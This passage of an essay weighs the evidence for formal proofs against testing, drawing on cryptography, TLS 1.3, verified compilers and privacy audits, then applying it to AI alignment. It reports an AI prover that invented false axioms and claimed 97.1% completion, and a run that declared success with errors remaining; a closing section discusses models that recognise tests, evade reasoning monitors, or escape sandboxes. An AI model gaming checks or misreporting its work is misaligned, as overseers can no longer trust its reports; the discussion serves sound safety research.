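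The reduction would have needed a security definition that lets the attacker obtain decryptions, and even that would not have covered Manger's later attack on OAEP.

Koblitz and Menezes had complained that cryptographers complicate their designs just to get a proof to work. Damgård replied that the extra part may be what stops an attack nobody has thought of. In his example, an attacker records all the encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into one computer and reads its private key and messages. The attacker uses what they find to choose the next computer, and repeats the process. Damgård knew of no proof that, with ordinary public-key encryption, the attacker learns only the messages sent to the computers they broke into, even though this seems obvious.

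The natural way to prove security is to show that a simulator that doesn't know the messages could produce everything the attacker sees. But the simulator has to produce the ciphertexts first, and it learns a computer's real messages only when the attacker breaks into that computer. By then each ciphertext decrypts to something else, so the attacker would notice the difference.

Cryptographers got around this with non-committing encryption, which lets the simulator create a fake ciphertext and later make it appear to contain any message. But the sender and receiver have to exchange extra messages and create new keys every time they communicate. Nobody knew whether this extra work prevented a real attack or only made the proof possible. Most practitioners kept using ordinary encryption, which Damgård thought was fine as long as they understood the risk. So even a strong supporter of proofs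 like Damgård weighed the benefit of a proof against the extra work it required.

Koblitz and Menezes don't reject proofs either. On their website, Another Look, they object to the "misleading hype" around proofs and recommend dropping the term "provable security", but their later survey lists several benefits of proofs. Writing a proof forces people to be precise, and a proof rules out some kinds of attack. If designers get stuck on a proof, the obstacle may also point to a real weakness.

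They would prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because people expect to be able to question an argument. They worry that most people don't expect to read or question a proof, and that researchers may see little point in studying a system that somebody has already proved secure.

The Journal of Cryptology's *Editor's Note* (2007) reports that some cryptographers thought the journal shouldn't have published the original paper. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the paper's claims "utterly wrong". But the two sides agreed about most of what a reduction can and can't establish. They disagreed mainly about how often proofs prevent mistakes and how often they mislead people, which researchers could count.

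### Counting broken systems

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, pointed out that neither side had compared the failure rates of systems with and without proofs. Damgård had written that design errors "usually" get around the hard problem, but gave only anecdotes as evidence. Koblitz and Menezes had collected many failures of systems with proofs, but hadn't counted the failures of other systems or the total number of each kind. If attackers had broken 20 of 200 systems with proofs and 20 of 40 without, a survey of the failures with proofs would look alarming even though those systems were broken one-fifth as often.

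Bernstein then counted failures among the 69 designs that NIST accepted in 2017 for its competition to find encryption and signature systems that resist quantum computers. He counted a design as broken if a published attack on its smallest version took less work than trying every AES-128 key, and he treated unclear cases as unbroken.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
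| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those that survived the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Researchers broke 21 of the designs during the first round, according to Bernstein's list, though the paper gives the number as 20 in one place. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the designs NIST chose failed more often than the surviving designs as a whole. Of the 20 survivors that NIST rejected, researchers broke only two. If NIST had picked at random, the chance of doing this badly would have been below 1%.

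NIST may have favored fast designs, which could be less secure, or its choices may have attracted more attackers. The 1% figure also assumes that designs fail independently, which isn't true. One paper broke four of NIST's choices and another broke two, so the ten failures come from about six separate attacks.

None of this shows whether proofs help, because Bernstein grouped the designs by what happened to them in the competition, not by whether they had proofs. Grouping them by proofs would be difficult. "This system is as secure as itself" is a valid theorem about any system, so researchers would first have to decide which reductions count. They could, for example, accept only reductions from problems that people outside the design team had studied for at least five years. They would also have to account for the possibility that more experienced teams write more proofs.

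The count is still useful as a baseline. About half of the designs that specialists entered in a major competition failed within six years, and a quarter of those that survived a round of public review failed later. HAWK's failure after two rounds of review was therefore not very unusual. With failure rates this high, a method that prevents only a third of failures could be well worth using.

### TLS before and after proofs

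TLS, the protocol that protects connections between browsers and websites, allows a more direct comparison because its developers changed how they worked. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) calls the old method "Design, Release, Break, Patch". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocol, published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008, and responded to attacks as they appeared. Researchers found many serious weaknesses in TLS 1.2 and earlier versions. For instance, van der Merwe and colleagues recovered users' passwords from connections that used RC4, an old cipher.

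When the IETF began work on TLS 1.3 in 2014, it asked researchers to analyze the drafts before release, a process van der Merwe calls "Design, Break, Fix, Release". One group, including van der Merwe, modeled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a protocol or searches for an attack on it. The draft had the properties they wanted. But when they added a planned feature to the model that would let a client prove its identity later in a connection, they found that an attacker could impersonate the client. The feature was not yet in use, so no users were at risk.

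Researchers also wrote proofs about TLS 1.3 by hand and with other tools. One of them was Kobeissi, who later wrote *Verification Theatre*. Kobeissi explains in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (nadim.computer, 2019) that the researchers concentrated on the kinds of attack that had done the most damage to earlier versions. Some of the proofs ruled out two of these, Logjam and Triple Handshake, even for computers that still ran TLS 1.2 alongside TLS 1.3.

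The proofs didn't cover everything. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, described an attack on TLS 1.3 that none of them had ruled out. Two computers can skip the usual certificates if they already share a secret key. Suppose Alice's computer and Bob's share such a key, and each can both open connections and accept them. The attack works as follows:

1. Alice's computer sends Bob's a request to connect.
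2. The attacker intercepts the request and sends it back to Alice's computer.
3. Alice's computer treats it as a new request from Bob's and replies, using the shared key.
4. The attacker sends that reply back too. Alice's computer checks it with the shared key and concludes that it has reached Bob's.

Alice's computer is now connected to itself. The attacker never learns the key and can't read anything, but Alice might believe, for example, that Bob's computer has stored her backup. Similar attacks were already well known.

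Kobeissi gives two reasons why the proofs he worked on didn't reveal the attack. In one set of models, authentication counted as successful if both ends of the connection belonged to owners of the key, so a client could connect to itself and meet the definition. A second set assumed that each key was shared by one client and one server that never swapped roles. This assumption rules out the attack, but the TLS standard didn't require it. In the terms used here, the first set had a wrong specification, and the second left out something that real computers can do.

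UMBC's *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* suggests that researchers using formal tools missed the attack because they weren't looking for that kind of attack. Kobeissi considers the practical harm very limited, because a program that receives its own messages will usually treat them as corrupt and close the connection. That seems right for browsers, but less so for the networks Drucker and Gueron were considering, where every computer acts as both client and server.

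Selfie is a poor argument for going back to the old method, because TLS 1.2 is vulnerable to it too, according to wolfSSL, which makes a TLS library. But the better record of TLS 1.3 isn't all due to proofs. Its designers removed many old options and knew about two decades of attacks on earlier versions. Attackers have also had less time to study it, since it was published ten years after TLS 1.2. The impersonation attack on the draft is better evidence that formal analysis helps, because the analysis exposed a specific flaw before release.

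The IETF evidently thinks the new method works. In an official IETF recommendation, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (2026), Salz and Aviram cite TLS 1.3's "comprehensive security proofs" as one reason for the requirement. The TLS developers also have a permanent team, described in the IETF's *TLS FATT*, that decides which changes need formal analysis. This work takes continuing effort, and a proposal by people who do such analyses, the IETF's *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), lists problems including slow responses and other IETF groups bypassing the team.

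### Bugs in verified software

Ordinary software provides a fairer test, because researchers can look for bugs in verified and unverified programs in the same way. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this for compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

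One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program should. The researchers found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. They found no case of wrong code in the verified part after about six years of processor time spent on testing. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part. CompCert does fewer optimizations than the big commercial compilers, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

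In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep data consistent across several computers. All the bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code that connected the verified part to the rest of the computer. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, even though such protocols are known to be hard to get right.

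Both studies fit the pattern Kobeissi later found in cryptographic libraries, where most of the bugs were outside the verification boundary. A proof about code seems to work very well for the code and property it covers. How much it protects users depends on how many of the dangerous mistakes would otherwise have been among those it covers.

A large verification project may find few new errors. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest, with prizes, to verify the code that almost every program in the Rust programming language uses. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but the library contains about 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", where programmers have to prevent these errors themselves. After sixteen months, automatic tools had verified 11,970 of the library's 33,955 functions, or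 about 35%, and the project had found no new memory safety vulnerabilities.

It did find missing safety labels and incorrect comments. It also found that some instructions that process several numbers at once gave wrong results, but it found this through random testing, not a proof.

Cook and colleagues take the lack of new vulnerabilities as a sign that Rust's existing tests work well, but another possible reason is that the tools verified the easier functions. About 85% of the verified functions contain no unsafe code of their own. The tools skipped 9,635 functions because those functions work with many types of data, and nobody had completed the contest's challenges on code that several threads run at once. Over three years, developers reported more than 74 bugs that could undermine Rust's safety guarantees. Counting how many of those bugs were in functions that the tools can now verify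 would show what earlier proofs could have prevented.

The proofs may be more valuable for future versions, where they can catch new mistakes. A new version of Rust comes out every six weeks, and the project reruns its proofs whenever someone proposes a change to its copy of the library. A test suite can also catch new mistakes, but only on the inputs it tries.

### What a proof costs now

The main objection to proofs used to be how much work they took. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 verified systems in which the largest projects covered at most a few hundred thousand lines of code and took expert teams several person-years. AI has greatly reduced that work.

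Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used an AI system to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. They gave the system a statement of what each public function should do and a set of trusted facts. Running on the model Claude Fable 5, the system wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's own verification project had taken three people five months. For a second library, which encrypts data with the ChaCha20 cipher, the system took 15 minutes and cost $4.14 to run after people had written the specification.

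As Sun and colleagues point out, comparing 11.4 hours with five months is misleading. The 11.4 hours don't include the time people spent writing the specifications, collecting the trusted facts and deciding the order of the proofs. The researchers had also developed their system on the same library. The proof shows only that the functions compute the specified results, so it doesn't rule out timing leaks like KyberSlash or errors in the specifications.

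An earlier version of the system shows the risk of trusting a cheap proof too soon. It had the human-written specifications and only had to fill in the proofs. After $1,452 of computing, it reported completing 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 of its proofs depended on axioms it had made up, ten of which were false. One false axiom was, in effect, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

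The instructions prohibited inventing axioms or breaking other proofs, but nothing enforced this. An automatic check did enforce the rule against changing the specifications, and that rule was never broken. The researchers then added automatic checks for new axioms and broken proofs elsewhere in the library. In fresh sessions, the same model then found real proofs for corrected versions of all 11 statements, at a cost of $45. When the researchers ran Claude Fable 5 on the later task without their checks and tools, the run cost $1,117 and its final output reported the task as finished, but seven errors remained.

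For code with a clear specification, cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to do without a proof.

### How a proof can make a system less safe

A developer who has a proof may do less testing. In the table, a system starts with ten serious flaws. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Flaws the proof rules out | Flaws that testing then finds | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 0 | 8 of 10 | 2 |
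| Proof, and equally good testing | 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Proof, but only of things testing would have caught | 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| Proof, and much less testing | 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 |

In the second row, the proof halves the number of remaining flaws. In the third, it adds nothing, which may be close to what happened with the Rust library. In the last row, the system is worse off than with no proof, even though the proof is correct and rules out half the flaws. With these numbers, the proof does harm unless the developer still finds at least three of the five flaws it doesn't rule out.

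Bluetooth may be a real example of too little scrutiny. Koblitz and Menezes describe how two devices set up a shared key. Each picks a secret whole number, uses it to calculate a point on an elliptic curve, and sends the point's coordinates, x and y, to the other. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two match. This comparison is meant to reveal whether an attacker changed the points on the way.

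In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the procedure. Real devices calculate the six-digit number from the x-coordinates and some random values, without using y. An attacker can therefore replace both y-coordinates with zero, and the displays still match. Multiplying such a point by any even number gives the curve's zero point, which many devices represent as (0, 0). If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices compute the key 0, which the attacker knows.

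Lindell's proof was about a slightly different and safer procedure, in which the six-digit number depended on the whole point, so the owner would almost certainly have noticed the change. The proof didn't create the flaw in Bluetooth's design, but it may have given people a reason not to look for it. Nobody knows whether they would have found the flaw sooner without the proof.

Proofs can also lead designers to remove a useful safeguard. MQV, a method for agreeing on keys, checks that the other side's public key is valid in order to stop a known attack. When Hugo Krawczyk designed HMQV, a faster variant with a proof, he left this check out because it seemed unnecessary for the proof. The proof turned out to have mistakes, and some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to that attack.

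A developer could make the same mistake with an AI system, for example by switching off human review of unusual actions once a verified gate is in place. A safeguard may still be useful even if it isn't part of the theorem. Before removing it, the developer should find out why it was added and which of the proof's premises might fail unnoticed. Adding a safeguard is usually less risky, but it can still change the system enough that the theorem no longer applies, as with the marked version of Rabin's scheme.

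### Whether this carries over to alignment

The results for compilers and distributed systems apply most directly to the ordinary software around an AI, such as a gate that checks the AI's actions or the sandbox it runs in. This software has the same kinds of bugs as any other, and with AI, proofs about it now take little work. A developer should probably have such proofs wherever the specification is clear, and put extra effort into testing the unverified code that connects the parts.

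The record is harder to apply to proofs about the AI itself. Damgård's main argument is that a reduction rules out shortcuts around a well-studied hard problem, but most proposed alignment proofs have neither a reduction nor such a problem. The researchers who analyzed TLS 1.3 could also use about twenty years of attacks on earlier versions to decide what to rule out. Alignment researchers have some examples of AI systems misbehaving, but no comparable history for systems more capable than people. Even with such a history, a proof can miss a familiar type of attack if nobody thinks to include it, as the Selfie attack on TLS 1.3 showed.

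Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue that AI needs guarantees based on more than testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate more than 60-fold, to below 0.4% per decade. If alignment proofs reduced AI failures by anything like that much, they would be worth almost any effort or expense.

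But the engineers did this with a good theory of loads and materials, not by formally proving that each bridge was safe. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, as did lessons from bridges that collapsed. The comparison is therefore a reason to work on a theory of how AI systems learn and behave, but we can't use it to estimate how much a proof would reduce risk before such a theory exists. It also leaves out the possibility that a misaligned AI would look for weak points in its own design.

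MIRI took a stronger position in 2013, saying of friendly AI that "If we prove it correct, it might work" and that without a proof it definitely won't. Cryptography's record supports the first claim. The second would be false of cryptography, because RSA and AES have protected people for decades without a proof that breaking them is as hard as solving some other well-studied problem.

MIRI could reply that people may get no second attempt with a powerful AI. That is a good reason to analyze such a system before running it, as the IETF did with TLS 1.3, but it doesn't show that every system without a proof would fail. MIRI also didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AGI, and suggested that a proof might cover only its top layer of control. If so, the 16 bugs in verified distributed systems are a reason to worry about everything that layer connects to.

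Whether an alignment proof is worth having also depends on what the developer would do without it. Suppose that an AI system has a 5% chance of causing serious harm if deployed without a proof, and that the work of proving it safe would reduce this to 0.85%, the figure calculated earlier for a proof whose failed premises lead to harm one time in ten. If the developer would deploy the system anyway, the proof removes most of the risk. But if the developer would otherwise keep it switched off, deploying it because of the proof raises the risk from zero to 0.85%. When a system could do irreversible damage, the people deciding should therefore ask whether they would accept a risk of that size, and not only whether the proof has made the system safer.

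## Combining a proof with adversarial testing

A developer who finds a 0.85% risk of serious harm too high won't lower it much by improving the theorem, because almost all of that risk comes from premises that may be false. Adversarial testing, a deliberate search by people or machines for situations in which a system fails, can lower it. Testers should attack the premises directly, because the proof covers every case inside them, and a search there will find no failures unless the proof or one of its premises is wrong.

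Koblitz and Menezes have said this about cryptography, and the formal-methods specialist who considers proofs about learned networks a nonstarter says much the same about AI. The specialist treats formal verification as one layer of defence among several. Safety engineers compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only where the holes line up. A proof is only one slice, because it doesn't show that the specification matches the world. The specialist admits that a superintelligent AI could probably escape from a formally verified sandbox through a side channel, but is betting that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous. People could then use these systems to strengthen sandboxes, power grids and the software that administrators use to log in to servers.

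According to the same specialist, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace layers. Closing the gap would be better if anyone could do it, and closing even part of it makes a proof more valuable. But nobody can show that a list of channels is complete, so a developer has to plan for the part that is still open.

### A privacy guarantee that failed a test

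Machine learning has one formal guarantee that researchers have attacked in this way for years. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model, or any other published result, can reveal about a single record in the data behind it. Suppose a hospital trains one model on its patients' records and another on the same records plus one more. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. The training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

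P(the first dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the second dataset gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with the datasets swapped. If ε is close to zero, the two datasets produce nearly the same range of models, so the finished model reveals almost nothing about the extra patient. The δ is a small allowance, often one in 100,000.

The definition also limits how well anyone can guess whether a record was in the training data. If the guesser wrongly says yes for 1% of the models trained without the record, they can correctly say yes for at most about e^ε × 1% of the models trained with it. For ε = 0.21 that is 1.23%, which is hardly better than chance.

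The usual way to get this guarantee is a training method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's weights (its gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise in proportion to the sensitivity, which is the most that one example could change the batch's result.

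*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) proposed a variant that applies limits inside each layer of the network, and reported more accurate models at lower values of ε than earlier work. The published code trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) described this result as about 30 times better than the state of the art and tested it.

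They started with the standard set of 60,000 digits and made a second set by adding one mislabeled picture with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models on each set and measured each model's error on the extra picture. If the error was below 2.64, they guessed that the model had been trained on that picture.

This guess was wrong for 174 of the models trained without the picture. If ε were 0.21, the guess should have been right for at most about 216 of the models trained with the picture, but it was right for 4,922. Even after a very generous allowance for luck, the true ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

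A tester who tries many attacks and reports the best one may just have been lucky. So Tramèr and colleagues chose the picture from 25 candidates and the threshold of 2.64 in preliminary runs, then threw away all the models from those runs and trained new ones. They also trained far more models than they needed. A thousand would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

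The mistake was in the code, which didn't run the training method that the theorem covered. It averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 examples before applying the limit of 0.01 to the gradient, so one example could change the result by 0.01. But the code calculated the sensitivity as 0.01 divided by 4,096, as if the limit had come before the averaging, and therefore added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed.

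A test requiring much less computation would have caught this bug. If one example can change a batch's result by at most s, then a batch of 4,096 examples can't produce a gradient longer than 4,096 × s. The published code exceeded this limit. With the right amount of noise, the models became significantly less accurate, so the bug probably accounted for much of the apparent advance. It makes sense to start testing with guarantees that are far better than everyone else's.

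### Newer audits

Researchers call tests like this privacy audits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists two purposes for them, checking that the guarantee holds in practice and estimating how much a system really leaks. By then, audits and other checks had found bugs in many implementations, and some of those bugs destroyed the guarantee.

An audit that looks only at finished models can show that something is wrong, but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, find where by testing the proof's premises inside the program. They run the program on one dataset and save every noisy result. Then they run it on a dataset that differs by one record, but with the saved results reused. Any part of the program that is supposed to use only the noisy results should behave exactly as before. If it doesn't,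 it must be getting private data some other way.

The second run also tests the declared sensitivity. In the paper's example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise suited to a sensitivity of 1. With three records the number before noise is 6, and with four it is 8. Adding one record changes the number by 2, so two runs, instead of thousands, are enough to show that the declared sensitivity is wrong.

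Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program removed extreme values from the data but then calculated its answer from the original data. Another added no noise under certain settings. A third used up its privacy allowance twice but reported doing so only once. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

Some false premises come from a choice that looks harmless. The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes that a separate random draw decides whether each example goes into each batch. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, which is faster, but still report the ε from the standard proof. The difference matters because a shuffled example always appears exactly once in each pass through the data, whereas with separate draws it might not appear at all. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues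 (2026), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited models trained with shuffling. For one language model with a reported ε of 3, they measured 12.7. An ε of 3 limits the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition to about 20, while an ε of 12.7 allows it to reach about 330,000. The gap between the reported and measured ε was much smaller with large batches and weaker attackers.

A premise can also fail in code that the developers of a proved system didn't write. OpenDP is a privacy library that generates random noise using a method with a proof of correctness. In *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler*, Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew a million samples of this noise and saw small, evenly spaced bumps in what should have been a smooth curve. The bumps stayed when they changed the source of randomness, so they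 tested each step of the calculation separately. The earliest step to fail should have returned yes 66.43% of the time but returned it 66.96% of the time.

The cause was an outside library for exact fractions, which incorrectly divided some fractions by whole numbers. Dividing 3/10 by 3 should give 1/10, but the faulty formula gives 1/9 because it divides 10 by 3 too early and drops the remainder. The library's developers had corrected the formula in their working copy but had never released the correction. OpenDP now does this division itself. The bumps would have been easy to miss because grouping the samples into wider bars on the chart smoothed them away.

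An audit can also reveal that a guarantee is true but weaker than it sounds. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* is a language model with a billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of text in its training data. Independent testers tested the model on 15,000 sequences that occur often in a large public collection of text, and found that it had memorized 7.6% of them exactly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which protects one sequence at a time. If the same text is in ten sequences, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε ≤ 20, which allows a ratio of 485 million instead of 7.4. To know how well the guarantee protects a secret, someone has to know how many times the secret appears in the training data.

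### When a test finds nothing

These audits can refute a guarantee but not confirm it. If the checkerboard picture hadn't exposed a leak, another picture might have. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that an audit gives only a lower bound on the leakage, because nobody can search every possible dataset and every possible result.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the test is better at detecting flaws. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three audits that each need only one training run. The auditor plants many unusual examples, called canaries, in the training data and looks for traces of them. On a system whose proof allows an ε of 8, the three audits measured about 3.3, 4.7 and 6.7. If a faulty program claimed an ε of 4 but leaked as much as this system, the first audit would pass it, because 3.3 is below 4, while the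 other two would catch it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports a real test in which the choice of method mattered. The researchers planted a bug that made a program limit the gradients after averaging them instead of before. One method of analysing the results detected the bug and another did not.

The most recent audit to find no violation comes from Meta. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) tested a system that generates artificial text by having users' devices vote on which candidate texts are most like their own, with noise added to the votes. The proof limited the privacy loss, ε, to 1.695. The best of eight attacks reached 1.11, using an artificial user whose records were random strings. The best attack with natural text reached 0.68. Ordinary users may therefore have more privacy than the theorem guarantees, or there may be a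 better attack that nobody has tried. But an attack that reaches about two-thirds of the limit can't be very weak, so this result is more reassuring than an audit that detects almost no privacy loss.

### Two programs with machine-checked proofs

Tests of verified software show that it works well to target the limits of what was proved. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any file under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in many variations of a file and check for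 crashes, for about 19 hours.

In 105.8 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs, both in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It didn't check the size an archive stated for its contents, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

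The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code every Lean program needs to run. To allocate n bytes of memory for a program, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't cover a file that an attacker has written by hand, because such a file might not be one that lean-zip's compressor would produce. Anyone choosing what to test could have seen this from the theorem alone.

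Testing and proof can also find the same bug. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. One part was SHAKE, a hash function whose output can be as long as the user wants. SymCrypt copies most of this output in units of 8 bytes. Suppose a program asks for 3 bytes and later for 21 more. The second answer should begin with the 5 bytes left over from the first unit and continue with two whole units. SymCrypt wrote the 5 bytes correctly but then copied the two units to the start of the answer, overwriting them and leaving the last 5 bytes of the answer unfilled.

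A program that requests all its output at once never triggers this bug, so simple tests would miss it. The proof failed for a request that starts in the middle of a unit, and the AI agent working on it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers found the bug separately through differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.

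Ho and colleagues describe two other errors in the code. An outside audit had also found one of them, an incorrect internal check on the size of a number. They mention no independent discovery of the other, which was in a function that compares two lists of numbers. The function was supposed to return 255 if the lists were equal and 0 otherwise, but it shifted a value by 8 binary places instead of 16. As a result, it wrongly returned 255 when the combined difference between the lists was 65,535, the largest possible. A proof has to cover every possible difference, so it could not leave out this case.

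The project also used testing where it had no proof. The proofs rely on descriptions of 133 special processor instructions. The researchers wrote executable models for 122 of these instructions and compared such models with real processors. The proofs don't cover timing leaks, so SymCrypt's developers use other methods to check the compiled program for them.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

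A proof and a test work well together because they tend to miss different flaws. The same is true of the protections in a running system. Many internet connections, for example, now combine an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard. The two computers agree on one secret with each method and derive the encryption key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods to get the key.

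A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve part, and a better lattice attack might break ML-KEM. There is little reason to expect both at the same time. If the December 2026 disclosures concern elliptic curves, as some people guess, ML-KEM will still protect connections that use both methods.

Cryptographers disagree about whether to keep the older elliptic-curve layer alongside ML-KEM. In mid-2026 the IETF was deciding whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM alone in TLS. One supporter did not consider the risk severe, arguing that no known attack uses the special structure of ML-KEM's lattices to do better than general methods. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) replies that this leaves out undiscovered attacks and software bugs. Most ML-KEM libraries have needed patches for KyberSlash, the timing leak in division. The post also cites a February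 2026 paper that reports a slightly better attack using exactly that structure. It compares the elliptic-curve layer to a seatbelt, which is little burden and helps when something else has failed. Keeping the layer seems right, at least until people have much more experience with ML-KEM software.

The benefit depends on what the two layers have in common. Suppose the elliptic-curve method has a 10% chance of failing during the years when a message has to stay secret, and ML-KEM has a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. But both methods need random numbers, and a predictable random number generator could reveal both secrets. If there is a 1% chance of that, the total risk is about 1.5%, and most of it comes from the generator that the layers share.

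For an AI system, the layers might be a verified gate that blocks forbidden actions and a monitor that flags suspicious ones, with both having to approve every action. They rely on different premises, since the gate depends on its specification and the monitor on its ability to recognize suspicious actions. They would still fail together if they ran on one server and the AI broke into it, or if the same faulty translation code described the action to both. Two monitors built from the same language model are a weaker combination, because one message may fool both. A developer should list what the layers share and test those parts hardest.

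### How much doubt testing removes

In the earlier example, the chance that at least one premise of an alignment proof was false came to about 8.5%. If p is this chance and testers would catch a share c of false premises, then after tests that find nothing the chance is

p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

With p = 0.085 and c = 0.8, this is 0.017 / 0.932, or about 1.8%. If the tests catch only 30% of false premises, it is 6.1%.

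| Testing, with no flaw found | Share of false premises it would catch | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.5% |
| Weak tests | 30% | 6.1% |
| One good team | 80% | 1.8% |
| A second team that catches half of what the first would miss | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two good teams with independent blind spots | 96% | 0.4% |

To get below 0.1%, the tests would have to catch about 99% of false premises, and few testers could justify a claim like that.

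Testing should focus on the largest source of doubt. Omitted channels are the largest source in that example, and tests that catch 80% of them and nothing else would reduce the total doubt to about 4.5%. Tests that catch only faulty reasoning, the smallest source, at the same 80% rate would reduce it only to 8.1%.

Testers can estimate their catch rate by having someone else plant flaws. If they find 16 of 20, the obvious estimate is 80%. But a team that catches only 60% would find at least 16 about one time in 20, and at 60% the remaining doubt is 3.6% instead of 1.8%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. The test should include flaws in every kind of premise, because a team that is good at finding timing leaks may miss gaps in a specification.

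If the tests find a flaw, more doubt remains after repairing it than if the tests had found nothing. The developer has learned that at least one premise was false and that the people who wrote the proof missed it, so other premises may be false too. The repaired system needs to be tested again.

Another problem is that the flaws left after testing are hard to find. A more capable AI may still find them, so doubt about the premises can fall while the chance that a remaining flaw leads to harm rises.

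### Models that recognize tests

A compression program behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, but an AI model may not. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, reports more signs that its model Astra detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that detects a test could behave well only during the test, and the result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

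Suppose a set of tests would catch 80% of false premises, but the model recognizes half of the situations that would reveal a flaw and behaves perfectly in those. The catch rate falls to 40%, and the chance that a premise is false despite a clean result is 5.3% instead of 1.8%. The testers may not notice, because a clean result looks the same either way. If they measured the catch rate by planting flaws in ordinary software or an older model, their estimate would be too high.

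If a model can recognize tests, some premises become much harder to test than others. This makes no difference for a timing leak in a chip or a parser that accepts a file's stated size without checking it, because testers can examine these without the model. It matters most for premises about the model itself, such as the assumption in debate that the model isn't avoiding good strategies during training. A developer should therefore prefer proofs whose premises don't depend on the model's cooperation. If the theorem is about a gate, for example, testers can send it forbidden actions from other models, people and fuzzers without involving the AI itself.

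Where a test does need the model, a more realistic test helps, though nobody can be sure that it is realistic enough. Developers can build tests from records of real use and compare how often the model does unusual things in tests and in deployment. They can also ask the model to tell tests from deployment. If it usually can, the tests are weak evidence. If it can't, that is mildly reassuring, but a model that was hiding its behavior might hide this ability too.

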